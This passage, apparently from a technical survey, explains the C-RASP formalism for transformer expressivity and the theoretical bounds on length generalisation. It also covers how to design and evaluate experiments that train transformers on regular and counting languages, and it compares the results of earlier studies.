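However, RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so when no program was known for a task, nobody could prove that none existed. Huang and colleagues solved this problem with C-RASP, a language of counts and comparisons that Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced in 2024. C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for studying transformers of this kind, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026).

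### Writing programs in C-RASP

A C-RASP program is a list of definitions. Each definition assigns a truth value or a whole number to every position i, based only on the symbols up to i.

| Operation | Notation | Value at position i |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol test | Qa(i) | true if the symbol at i is a |
| Logic | not P(i); P(i) and R(i) | the usual meaning |
| Count | #[j ≤ i] P(j) | the number of positions up to i where P is true |
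| Arithmetic | C(i) + D(i); C(i) − D(i); 1 | the usual meaning |
| Choice | P(i) ? C(i) : D(i) | C(i) if P(i) is true, otherwise D(i) |
| Comparison | C(i) ≤ D(i) | true if the comparison holds |

The program accepts a string if its last definition is true at the last position. Other comparisons, such as < and =, are abbreviations. MAJORITY needs three lines:

```
ones(i)   := #[j ≤ i] Q1(j)
zeros(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Q0(j)
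accept(i) := zeros(i) < ones(i)
```

On 10110 the final counts are three and two, so the program accepts. Round brackets nested at most four deep need two more lines, because the program must also check every earlier position:

```
opened(i) := #[j ≤ i] Qopen(j)
closed(i) := #[j ≤ i] Qclose(j)
bad(i)    := opened(i) < closed(i)  or  opened(i) > closed(i) + 4
errors(i) := #[j ≤ i] bad(j)
accept(i) := errors(i) = 0  and  opened(i) = closed(i)
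```

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but after the third symbol the program has counted two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so it records an error and rejects the string.

The same program recognises round brackets of any depth without the upper limit of four. No program exists for two kinds of bracket at unlimited depth, because the first half of a string affects the second half only through a fixed number of counts, each of which takes about log n bits to write down. If the first half is n opening brackets of arbitrary kinds, the program would need n bits to check that the closing brackets match.

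Huang and colleagues also proved that C-RASP cannot express PARITY or a simple form of the flip-flop language, which contains the strings whose last symbol other than e is b. Counts record how often each symbol has occurred but not which came last. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) connects this result to the errors that Liu and colleagues observed on flip-flop strings.

Both proofs also hold for an extended version of C-RASP whose programs can, for example, test whether a position is even or refer to the symbol a fixed distance back. The extended version corresponds to transformers with learned position embeddings, and the plain version corresponds to transformers without position embeddings.

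A transformer can carry out such a program by storing each count as a fraction of the positions seen so far, which it computes by attending equally to all of them. Comparing counts is harder because if two counts differ by one at position i, their fractions differ by only about 1/i, and this gap shrinks as the string gets longer. Huang and colleagues therefore let the feed-forward network use a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

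### The idealised learner and its guarantee

Huang and colleagues proved their guarantee for a learner that repeats the following steps for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. It considers every transformer that takes inputs of up to n symbols, with vectors of any width and weights of any finite precision. The position embeddings may affect the computation only in ways that stay the same when the whole string shifts.
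2. It keeps the transformers whose output matches the target on every string of length up to n/2.
3. From these it picks a transformer Tₙ whose complexity R is within 1/n of the lowest possible value:

R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

The infimum is over all transformers that step 2 keeps. The learner allows a margin of 1/n because there may be no transformer that attains the infimum.

R is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision, the largest rank of any value matrix, and the sizes of the weight matrices, embeddings and biases. It also includes the term

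Σ |p₁ᵀ Kᵀ Q pⱼ|²

where pⱼ is the embedding of position j, K and Q are the key and query matrices, and the sum runs over all layers, heads and positions. This term penalises attention that depends on position alone. Otherwise a transformer could have arbitrary attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training, and these would cause errors on longer strings. The width of the vectors does not count towards R.

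If an extended C-RASP program computes the target, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, Tₙ is correct on all strings of up to n symbols. If the program uses no position information, the same guarantee holds for transformers without position embeddings.

The proof works by elimination. The program translates into transformers whose complexity stays below a fixed bound at every length, so the learner never has to choose anything much more complex. Only finitely many different algorithms fit within that bound. Each wrong one fails on some string, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that string's length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

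The converse is still open. For addition and for copying with repeated symbols, Huang and colleagues proved that R must grow without limit. For PARITY they proved only that no program exists, so the guarantee does not apply, but this does not prove that the idealised learner fails.

Unlike SGD, this learner is given every string up to length n/2, and there are about 2.25 quadrillion bit strings of up to 50 symbols. It always fits its examples perfectly and nearly minimises R. SGD is not guaranteed to do either, and standard training does not include R in the loss. Huang and colleagues show that ordinary random initialisation tends to keep the position term bounded when the vectors are wide, but they do not prove that SGD leads to low R overall. An experiment also stops at some maximum length, which may be below the unknown N₀.

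The prediction nevertheless held up when Huang and colleagues used ordinary training. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 regular languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found an extended C-RASP program, and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. All 17 languages are in TC0, so membership in that class could not have predicted the difference.

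### Deciding whether a regular language has a program

Failing to find a C-RASP program for a language does not prove that none exists. For regular languages, Yang, Veseli and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides whether a program exists in the plain version of C-RASP. It takes the language's syntactic monoid, whose elements are the different effects that a string can have on membership, and runs in time polynomial in the number of elements. However, the monoid can be far larger than the language's automaton.

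The algorithm relies on the fact that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when a chain of bounded bracket counters can recognise it. Each counter goes up on some inputs and down on others, and it fails permanently if it leaves a fixed range. Its input includes the states of the counters before it in the chain. Algebraists call this kind of chain a wreath product.

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that chains of flip-flops and simple groups can recognize every regular language. C-RASP can express neither of these components, so their theory does not determine which languages C-RASP contains.

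The algorithm builds a chain of counters one at a time. At each step, it searches for an assignment of integers to the monoid's elements that respects concatenation, stays within bounds, and adds information the earlier counters lack. Only finitely many such assignments can be independent, so the search always ends. If the counters distinguish all the elements, the language has a program. Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that if they don't, a longer chain wouldn't work either.

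A simpler test can rule out many languages by hand. If a regular language is in C-RASP, all elements x and y of its syntactic monoid satisfy

(x y^ω)^ω x = (x y^ω)^ω

Here y^ω is the power of y that equals its own square. Every element of a finite monoid has exactly one such power. In terms of strings, we read x and then enough copies of y that doubling their number would change nothing. We repeat this block until doubling the number of blocks would also change nothing. Reading x once more must then have no effect.

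- The language "contains an a" has two elements, 1 for strings without an a and 0 for strings with one. Any product that includes 0 is 0. If x is 1, multiplying by x changes nothing, so the two sides are equal. If x is 0, both sides are 0. The language passes.
- PARITY has the elements keep and swap. Let x be swap and y be keep. Then y^ω is keep and x y^ω is swap. Two swaps make keep, which equals its own square, so (x y^ω)^ω is keep. The right side is therefore keep, but the left side is keep followed by swap, which is swap. PARITY fails.
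- The flip-flop has an element a that sets the memory to a, an element b that sets it to b, and an element 1 that leaves it alone. In any product the last write wins. Let x be a and y be b. Then y^ω is b, x y^ω is ab = b, and the right side is b. The left side is ba = a, so the flip-flop fails.

The test is stricter than star-freeness but looser than R-triviality. For example, the language of depth-one brackets passes although it is not R-trivial. A few languages pass but have no C-RASP program, so only the full algorithm can confirm that a program exists.

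### Two similar languages with different predictions

The strings made by joining copies of ab and bbaa form the language (ab+bbaa)*, and those made by joining copies of ab and aabb form (ab+aabb)*. Small automata recognise both languages, but only the first is in C-RASP.

The difficulty in (ab+aabb)* arises when the balance, the number of a's minus the number of b's so far, is 1. Either a new block has just begun with a, and the next symbol can be a or b, or the string is three symbols into aabb, and only b can follow. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the balance was more recently 0 or 2.

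This amounts to a flip-flop, because the two strings overwrite a one-bit memory. Reading ba leads to the first situation and reading baab leads to the second, regardless of the starting situation. With x = ba and y = baab, the equation fails just as it did above.

In (ab+bbaa)* the balance is −1 both after the first b of bbaa and after bba. Here, however, a program can detect the end of each long block, because the balance returns to 0 on an a. After ab it returns to 0 on a b. The following program uses this difference:

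```
balance(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Qa(j) − #[j ≤ i] Qb(j)
halfway(i)  := #[j ≤ i] (balance(j) = −2)
finished(i) := #[j ≤ i] (Qa(j) and balance(j) = 0)
inside(i)   := halfway(i) − finished(i)
```

In any string in the language, `inside` is 1 at the second and third symbols of each long block and 0 everywhere else. A string belongs to the language if `balance` stays between −2 and 1 and ends at 0, and `inside` is always 0 or 1. The program resets its memory by subtraction, so it never has to overwrite anything.

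Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on two formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 150 symbols. The transformers generalised on (ab+bbaa)* but not on (ab+aabb)*.

### Tests on 125 languages

In the same paper, Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, 100 of them from randomly generated regular expressions. For each language, they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and set aside a fifth for testing. They then tested the transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols, grouped by length in bands 50 symbols wide.

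The transformers had no position embeddings and had to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. A separator after each symbol marked where the model should answer. This kept the model from reading the latest symbol at the same position where it answers, a shortcut that would fail when irrelevant symbols came between the decisive symbol and the answer.

The transformers stayed nearly perfect far beyond 50 symbols on languages in C-RASP, but on the others their accuracy usually collapsed just past the training lengths. Yang, Veseli and colleagues found the same pattern when they used ten times as much data for the 100 generated languages, and on 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

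The models behind these results were selected from many training runs. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried 54 combinations of depth, number of heads, width and learning rate, and up to 24 larger ones if none of the first 54 was perfect at the training lengths. From the combinations that were perfect at those lengths, they chose the one most accurate on the longest test strings. They then trained it from up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping once five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and reported the best of these runs in the main results.

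This procedure favours success, which makes the failures outside C-RASP more convincing, since even the best run with the most promising settings did not generalise. The successes inside C-RASP are weaker evidence, because they show that training can find a rule that works on longer strings but not how often it does. Averaging over all five successful runs gave the same overall pattern, but this removes only the selection of the best run. The settings were still chosen for their accuracy on long strings, and runs that never became perfect at the training lengths were excluded.

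The results also seem to conflict with those of Li and Cotterell, whose transformers fully generalised only on R-trivial languages. Those transformers did not fully generalise on brackets of depth one, even though that language is in C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but not R-trivial. Li and Cotterell's models also had to decide whether a whole string belonged to the language, while the models in the newer experiment received feedback after every symbol.

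### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for C-RASP does not give a value for N₀. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) asked how long the training strings must be, given the complexity of the target rule. Their learner sees the correct label of every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. The length complexity is the shortest length at which the learner is certain to find every target rule up to a given complexity. No other learner can do better in the worst case.

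If simplicity means having few states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify an automaton with c states. The automaton for PARITY has two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. Since the empty string belongs to PARITY and 1 does not, the start state must accept, the second state must reject, and a 1 must lead from the first to the second. The labels of 0, 10 and 11 determine the other three transitions. Very short strings therefore contain enough information for a learner that selects the smallest automaton consistent with the labels to identify PARITY, but transformers evidently tend to learn other rules.

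For C-RASP programs with one layer of counting, Chen, Ma and Li proved a bound proportional to T², where T limits the size of the constants in the program. Such a program can recognise MAJORITY with very small constants. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with K heads, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K. These two-layer programs cannot use a fixed limit such as "at most four more opening than closing brackets", so they cannot recognise brackets of bounded depth.

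Chen and colleagues also showed that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs define the same language. If we could compute a sufficient length for all programs up to a given size, we could compare two programs by running both on every string up to that length, because any difference would show up there. Conversely, if we can decide whether two programs are equivalent, we can list all pairs of programs up to the given size that define different languages, find the shortest string that separates each pair, and take the length of the longest one. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, so they have no computable bound.

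### No general bound from depth two

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that C-RASP has no computable length generalization bound either, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

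The reduction turns any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. It first breaks the equation into smaller ones of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. Each variable's value is the number of times its symbol occurs in the string, so the program can check constants and sums by comparing counts.

Multiplication needs a string with a repeating pattern. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

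xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

without the spaces. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks that y and Y alternate and that the other symbols are in the right places. At each y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at each Y, the two numbers must be equal. Every block of z's therefore has as many symbols as there are x's, and the number of blocks equals the number of y's.

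The full program joins the strings for all the steps, with a separator between them, and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it occurs. An algorithm that could decide whether a C-RASP program rejects every string would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. Deciding whether a program rejects every string is a special case of deciding whether two programs are equivalent, so no computable length bound exists.

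This carries over to transformers with two or more layers that round their stored values to a fixed number of bits but compute attention averages without rounding. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) does give a finite bound for a class of two-layer transformers whose outputs must change gradually as their inputs change. But the known translations of C-RASP into transformers all need a sudden jump to compare counts.

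A computable bound does exist for the positive fragment of C-RASP, whose programs cannot subtract. These programs can count only up to a fixed threshold, so they cannot compare two counts that may both grow without limit. The fragment has the same power as transformers that also round their attention weights, which recognise only the R-trivial languages. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the necessary length is exponential in the size of the program in the worst case. For example, the condition "there are exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only about 20 bits to write. If a is the only symbol in the alphabet, the only string that meets this condition is a million symbols long, so shorter training strings cannot distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

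### What the bounds mean for real training

Every C-RASP program has some finite length at which the learner succeeds, but no algorithm can calculate, from program size alone, a length that is sufficient for all programs of that size. This does not mean that any particular language requires impossibly long strings. The proof uses programs that encode arbitrary equations, which are very different from the programs for MAJORITY or shallow brackets.

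Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that their bounds help explain why transformers fail on sufficiently long strings. They argue that a learner with less data and weaker optimisation than their ideal one can only do worse. This is true of guarantees that cover every program, but SGD may still find the right rule for a particular language from short strings because it happens to favour that rule. The bounds therefore mean that perfect results on all the tested lengths cannot, in general, guarantee that a transformer is correct at every length, but they do not explain why one fails on a language with a short program.

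Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number of training strings as well as their length. They study transformers that round all their computations to a fixed precision and have no position embeddings. Any disagreement between such a transformer and the correct rule must already appear on some string of at most C symbols, where C depends on the sizes of the transformers, the precision and the alphabet. If the strings are random, the error on longer strings is at most

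constant / (N × a(K))

where N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. With an alphabet of s symbols, a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a success probability of 1/s.

If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however many strings the training set contains. Once K reaches C, longer strings help a lot at first. With two symbols and C = 10, a(K) rises from 1/1,024 at K = 10 to about 0.59 at K = 20, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings the guarantee requires by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, extra length helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1.

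C is usually far too large to serve as a target for training. Henry and colleagues show that any such threshold must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, which is up to 65,536 for a 16-bit format. Yet the transformers in the 125-language experiment generalised after training on strings of at most 50 symbols. The trade-off between the number and length of training strings is more useful in practice. In experiments with a fixed total number of training symbols, Henry and colleagues found that fewer, longer strings could give higher accuracy on strings five times the training length.

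## Designing the training experiment

To test whether a transformer learns a language, a researcher has to choose what the network outputs, which strings it sees, how to train it and how to score it. Each choice can make the transformer look better or worse at the language than it is.

### What the network has to output

Experimenters use four main tasks. The table shows the correct outputs for 1001, a member of PARITY. All tasks except recognition require an output before the first symbol and after every symbol.

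| Task | Correct output for 1001 |
|---|---|
| Recognition | accept |
| Legal next symbols | {0, 1, end}, {0, 1}, {0, 1}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, end} |
| Automaton state | Even, Odd, Odd, Odd, Even |
| Language modelling | probabilities for 0, 1 and end at each of the five points |

A class such as TC0 is a set of languages that certain machines accept, so the theory describes recognition. Butoi and colleagues therefore argue that experiments meant to test claims about such classes should train recognisers. But a recogniser gets only one bit of feedback from each string, and the experimenter also has to produce strings outside the language.

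Training a model to predict the legal next symbols gives it feedback at every position. A symbol is legal after a prefix if some continuation leads to a string in the language, and ending is legal if the prefix itself is in the language. In PARITY both bits are always legal, so only the "end" label varies. It shows whether the number of ones so far is even, which a recogniser would have to learn to compute without these intermediate labels.

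When Butoi and colleagues added these labels to the recognition task, their selected transformer's accuracy on new PARITY strings of up to 40 symbols, the lengths used in training, rose from 60% to 95%. The labels therefore largely determined whether it learned PARITY at those lengths. On strings of up to 500 symbols, its accuracy rose only from 54% to 56%.

Richer labels do not make every regular language easy to learn. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn finite automata in general from these labels and do even slightly better than guessing. The result applies to neural networks, but it concerns the hardest automata and implies nothing about PARITY in particular.

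Training a network to predict the automaton's state, as in the experiment on 125 languages, also gives feedback at every position. The state determines whether the string belongs to the language, so a network that predicts it perfectly can also recognise the language, but a network that recognises the language may not be able to predict the state. For example, a recogniser for even pairs only has to determine whether the first and last symbols agree, while the five-state automaton also records which symbols they are.

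Language modelling needs no strings from outside the language, and it is how developers first train large language models. However, a model can reach a nearly optimal loss before it has learned anything about the rule. Suppose a generator of PARITY strings stops with probability 1/10 whenever the number of ones is even, and otherwise adds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A perfect model has an average loss of 0.828 per prediction. A model that ignores the number of ones and always gives "end" a probability of 1/19, its overall frequency, has a loss of 0.863, which is only 4% higher.

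Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. In Cycle Navigation, one of Butoi and colleagues' languages, each string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with the position reached. In an earlier experiment, recurrent networks that only had to output this position made no errors. When the task was to recognise valid strings, neither recurrent networks nor transformers exceeded 93.4% accuracy, and they struggled with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Training on other tasks alongside recognition did not reliably help. Across 18 languages, recognition alone was the best training objective more often than any combination.

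It also matters whether the network answers immediately or generates other symbols first. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer that generates text can serve as a recogniser. It appends new symbols to its input one at a time, and at the last step it outputs a probability of acceptance instead of a symbol. The added symbols give it more steps of computation, so its success is not evidence that a transformer could succeed by answering immediately.

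### Choosing the strings

An accuracy figure means little without the score that a trivial rule would get on the same strings. Half of all bit strings of a given length belong to PARITY, so guessing scores 50%. But the language that contains only repetitions of 01, such as 010101, has just one member among the about 1.1 trillion bit strings of length 40, so a network that always answers "no" would score almost exactly 100% on random strings of that length.

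If half the test strings come from the language, always answering "no" scores only 50%, but other shortcuts can still score well. A network could check only whether the first ten symbols are 0101010101. On strings of length 40, it would accept every member and wrongly accept one in 1,024 random non-members, for an accuracy of 99.95%.

Strings that are nearly in the language expose such shortcuts. Butoi and colleagues generate half of their negative strings at random and the other half by editing members, usually inserting, deleting or replacing only one or two symbols. If the result is still in the language, they start again. When they replace one symbol of a 40-symbol member, the error falls outside the first ten positions three times out of four, and the shortcut misses it. Even after training on such strings, their transformers had the highest loss on those one or two edits away from a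 member, both for repetitions of 01 and for brackets of depth three.

Sampling members of the language also takes care. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of strings over 64 letters that must contain aa. Suppose a program writes a 20-letter string, choosing each letter with equal probability from those that still allow a valid string. The chance of writing aa at any given point is only 1 in 4,096, so the program nearly always reaches the end without it and must add it there. A network trained on these strings could learn to look for aa at the end. Weighting each choice by the number of ways to complete the string avoids this by making every member of a given length equally likely.

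Experimenters should also choose the distribution of lengths deliberately. If a program picks uniformly from all bit strings of up to 40 symbols, 99.9% of its picks have more than 30 symbols. Butoi and colleagues therefore pick a length first, with every possible length equally likely, and then pick a string of that length.

### The MLRegTest benchmark

MLRegTest applies these precautions to 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 letters. Van der Poel and colleagues built the languages from hand-designed patterns and used algorithms to check that each belongs to its intended class and to no simpler one. They advise against generating automata at random, because when they tried it with up to 20 states and 10 letters, on average 88% of the resulting languages were strictly local. A strictly local language only forbids certain short substrings, so a machine can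 check a string by sliding a small window along it. A learner could do well on such a sample without handling any long-distance dependency.

Every language has training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, evenly split between members and non-members. Each string is 20 to 29 symbols long. Two of the four kinds of test set use the same lengths as training, and the other two use lengths from 31 to 50. At each range of lengths, one set contains random members and non-members, and the other contains pairs of a member and a non-member that differ by a single edit. The transformers' average accuracy was as follows.

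| Test lengths | Random strings | Pairs one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 96.1% | 75.8% |
| 31 to 50 | 88.1% | 69.0% |

Accuracy was 19 or 20 points lower on the one-edit pairs, but only 7 or 8 points lower on the longer strings. An experimenter who tested only random strings of the training lengths would have concluded that the transformers had learned these languages almost perfectly.

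The benchmark also shows that the alphabet can change a rule's difficulty. One of its languages consists of strings over 16 letters with an even number of a's. After training on 1,000 strings, a transformer scored 81% on the long one-edit pairs, far above what Butoi and colleagues' transformers achieved on PARITY. A random string of 25 letters contains only one or two a's on average, compared with 12 or 13 ones in a bit string of the same length, so counting a few a's may be enough for most of the test. This cannot fully explain the score, because an LSTM trained on the same strings did no better than guessing.

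### Choosing the model and its settings

The kind of position information a transformer uses affects how it handles strings longer than those in training. If the network learns a separate embedding for each position and no training string exceeds 40 symbols, training never adjusts the embedding for position 41, so accuracy may collapse just past the training lengths even on an easy language. Sine-wave encodings, which Butoi and colleagues used, define a vector for every position, but the vectors for later positions still do not appear in training. Leaving out position information avoids this problem but can make some languages impossible to express. Training the same network with several kinds of position information helps show whether a failure is due to the language or the encoding.

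The learning rate, batch size and network size can also determine whether training succeeds. Butoi and colleagues drew a new learning rate and batch size at random for every run. Van der Poel and colleagues instead tried 192 combinations of settings on 32 languages, then trained on all 1,800 languages with the combination that did best on average. Fixed settings make languages easier to compare, but they may work badly for a particular language.

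Differences in network size can also confound comparisons between architectures. In MLRegTest, the transformers had about 1.1 million weights, while the most accurate networks, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), had at most 15,000. Butoi and colleagues gave every architecture about 64,000 weights, which makes it harder to attribute differences in their results to size.

### Counting and scoring the runs

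Two runs with identical settings can end differently because they start from different random weights. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, and even ten may not be enough, since a procedure that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

A successful best run shows that training can find a solution, while the average over runs gives some idea of how reliably it does. When trained only on recognition, Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 66% on PARITY, but the best reached 100%. The wide spread suggests that a few runs solved the problem while the rest guessed, so the average isn't typical of any run. The transformers averaged 53% and the best reached only 54%, so they failed on both measures.

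Experimenters who report only one run usually choose it by its performance on validation strings, which are separate from the training and test strings. However, validation strings may not distinguish between runs that behave differently on longer strings. In one set of transformers trained on repetitions of 01, the run with the lowest validation loss was perfect on validation strings of up to 40 symbols but scored 55% on strings of up to 500. Another run from the same set scored 84% on the longer strings.

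Butoi and colleagues therefore used two validation sets. One contained strings of up to 40 symbols, the same limit as in training, and showed which rule the network tends to learn without guidance from longer strings. The other contained strings of up to 80 symbols, which were not used as training examples but helped the researchers decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. Using the longer strings gives a better indication of what the network can learn, but a success no longer shows that strings of up to 40 symbols were enough.

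A single accuracy figure over a wide range of lengths can also mislead. In Butoi and colleagues' test set, which covers lengths from 0 to 500, only about 8% of the strings have 40 symbols or fewer. A network that classifies all of those correctly and guesses on the rest scores 54%. The transformer trained with extra labels for PARITY scored 95% on short strings and 56% over the whole range, so it scored about 52% on strings of more than 40 symbols. It had learned PARITY at the training lengths and was close to guessing beyond them, but a reader who saw only the overall figure would think it had learned almost nothing.

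Discarding runs that never fit the training data is reasonable when an experiment tests length generalisation, because a network that fails on short strings has no rule to extend to longer ones. If the experiment tests learnability, those runs count as results, because they show how often training fails.

### Controlling how often a pattern occurs

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used probabilistic automata to investigate whether more examples would have helped. These automata assign a probability to each transition and to stopping in each state. One of them was the two-branch automaton described earlier, which joins aa\*, the strings of one or more a's, with a form of PARITY.

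A correlational study would give this automaton many sets of probabilities and sample one training set from each. It would then compare how often each training set visits a state with how well the model trained on it predicts what follows there. But training sets with few visits tend to come from different automata than those with many, and those automata may be easier or harder to learn for other reasons. In the causal version, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues fixed the number of visits in advance, which kept the mix of automata the same at every count.

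Sampling at random until a training set happens to have the right count would take far too long. Their algorithm instead calculates, for every state, the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more further visits before the string ends. It uses these probabilities to divide the total among the strings. For example, suppose each of two strings has no visits with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2. There are three ways to get exactly two visits in total:

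- none in the first string and two in the second, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- one in each, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- two in the first string and none in the second, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The algorithm picks one of these in proportion to its probability. It then generates each string symbol by symbol, weighting each choice by the probability that the rest of the string will make exactly the remaining visits.

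They also measured error separately for each state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a state q this is the average, over all prefixes that lead to q, of

Σ p(a | q) × log( p(a | q) / m(a | prefix) )

where p is the automaton's probability for the next symbol a, m is the model's, and the sum includes the end of the string. The divergence is zero if the two agree. In the PARITY generator described above, the model that ignores the number of ones has a divergence of 0.018 in the Even state and 0.054 in the Odd state. A single average over a large automaton could hide a serious error in a state that strings rarely reach.

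Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a two-branch automaton with 200 sets of probabilities and 500 strings per training set, the causal and correlational curves clearly differed. In another, a single random automaton with 40 states and varying probabilities, the two estimates differed at most of the states examined, sometimes by about a factor of ten when visits were rare.

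The researchers used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. In the correlational data, the divergence for a symbol rose with the symbol's frequency until about 250 occurrences, then fell. The initial rise would suggest that additional examples make a symbol harder to learn. But when the researchers set the number of occurrences themselves, the divergence fell as examples were added. Rare symbols had looked easy in the correlational data because the few automata that naturally produced so few occurrences of a symbol were also easier to learn.

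The method removes the effect of which automaton produced the data but does not hold everything else constant. To visit a PARITY state more often, a training set of 500 strings needs more PARITY strings or longer ones. The models also trained on the automaton's exact probabilities for every next symbol, which is much richer feedback than a recogniser gets. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used one network size per architecture, did not search for better settings, and reported only the best of ten runs on the two-branch automaton. They present the study as a demonstration of the method, so the fact that the transformer's error levelled off on PARITY is not strong evidence about transformers in general.

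### A checklist for negative results

Failed training runs cannot prove that transformers are unable to learn a language L, because a different procedure might succeed. They can support the narrower claim that a certain kind of transformer does not learn L under ordinary training. Before accepting even that, a reader needs to know:

- what the network had to output, which extra labels it received, and whether it could write symbols before answering
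- how the researchers sampled members and non-members, in what proportions and at which lengths
- what a trivial rule would score on the same test strings
- how accuracy on near misses compares with accuracy on random strings
- how accurate the network was on new strings of the training lengths, and how accuracy changed with length beyond them
- the network's depth, width, position information and start or end markers
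- which settings the researchers tried, and which strings they used to choose among them
- how many runs they trained, how many fit the training data, and the average, best and spread of the results
- whether more training data helped when the mix of strings stayed the same
- whether another architecture learned L from the same data, and whether the same transformer code learned a language known to be easy

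## Comparing the result with earlier experiments

Earlier experiments on the same or similar languages help show whether a new result is unusual. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and later work has changed the interpretation of several of them.

### Counting languages and periodic languages

In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) compared transformers of at most four layers with LSTMs on 27 languages. For most languages, the training set had 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The networks had to predict the legal next symbols at every position, and a test string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

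| Language | Rule | Transformer, up to 50 symbols | Transformer, 51 to 100 | LSTM, 51 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | two kinds of bracket, each balanced on its own, as in [(]) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D₁ | repetitions of ab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D₂ | one kind of bracket, at most two deep | 74.6% | 3.1% | 100% |
| (aa)* | an even number of a's and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 100% |
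| PARITY | even number of ones | 68.7% | 0% | 100% |

The scoring is strict because a string counts as correct only if every prediction in it is right. A network that gets each prediction right 99% of the time, independently, would score only about 47% on strings of 75 symbols. The same behaviour can therefore score 0% here and 50% in an experiment that grades one answer per string.

The transformers solved the counting languages by averaging. If an opening bracket has the value +1, a closing bracket has the value −1 and attention is uniform, the average at position i is the current depth divided by i. This average is zero when the brackets balance and negative if a closing bracket came too early. In trained networks, Bhattamishra and colleagues found nearly uniform attention and a correlation of 0.99 between the depth-to-position ratio and the attention output. When the language had a symbol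 that resets the count, networks with two layers reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, while those with one layer reached at most 56%.

The transformers that succeeded on these counting languages got information about order only from the causal mask. With absolute position encodings, accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ fell to 62% on strings of 51 to 100 symbols and to 5% on strings of 101 to 150.

A transformer needs position information to recognize the periodic language (aa)*, because every symbol is the same and an average of identical values never changes. In networks without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, learned position embeddings scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% beyond them. An encoding that alternates between −1 and 1 scored 100% in both ranges, but it failed completely on (aaaa)*, which has a period of four. So failure on (aa)* depends largely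 on the encoding. This agrees with the extended version of C-RASP, whose programs can test whether a position is even.

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers generalise on star-free languages of dot-depth one but not on more complex ones. Dot-depth measures how deeply a star-free description must nest concatenation, and the language of brackets at most n deep has dot-depth n. Later theory does not support this boundary. The C-RASP program given earlier for brackets at most four deep works for any other fixed limit, so transformers should be able to generalise on all these languages.

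Their argument that a transformer with only a causal mask cannot recognise D₂ also depends on the input having no start marker. They pointed out that the network's output stays constant while it reads a run of opening brackets. But if a start marker comes before the string, uniform attention gives that marker a weight of 1/(i + 1) after i brackets, which reveals i. Two experiments on the same language can therefore disagree because only one used a start marker.

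### Why the Chomsky hierarchy predicts transformers poorly

The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite number of states. Context-free languages also need a stack, where the machine can reach only the top item, and context-sensitive languages need a tape as long as the input.

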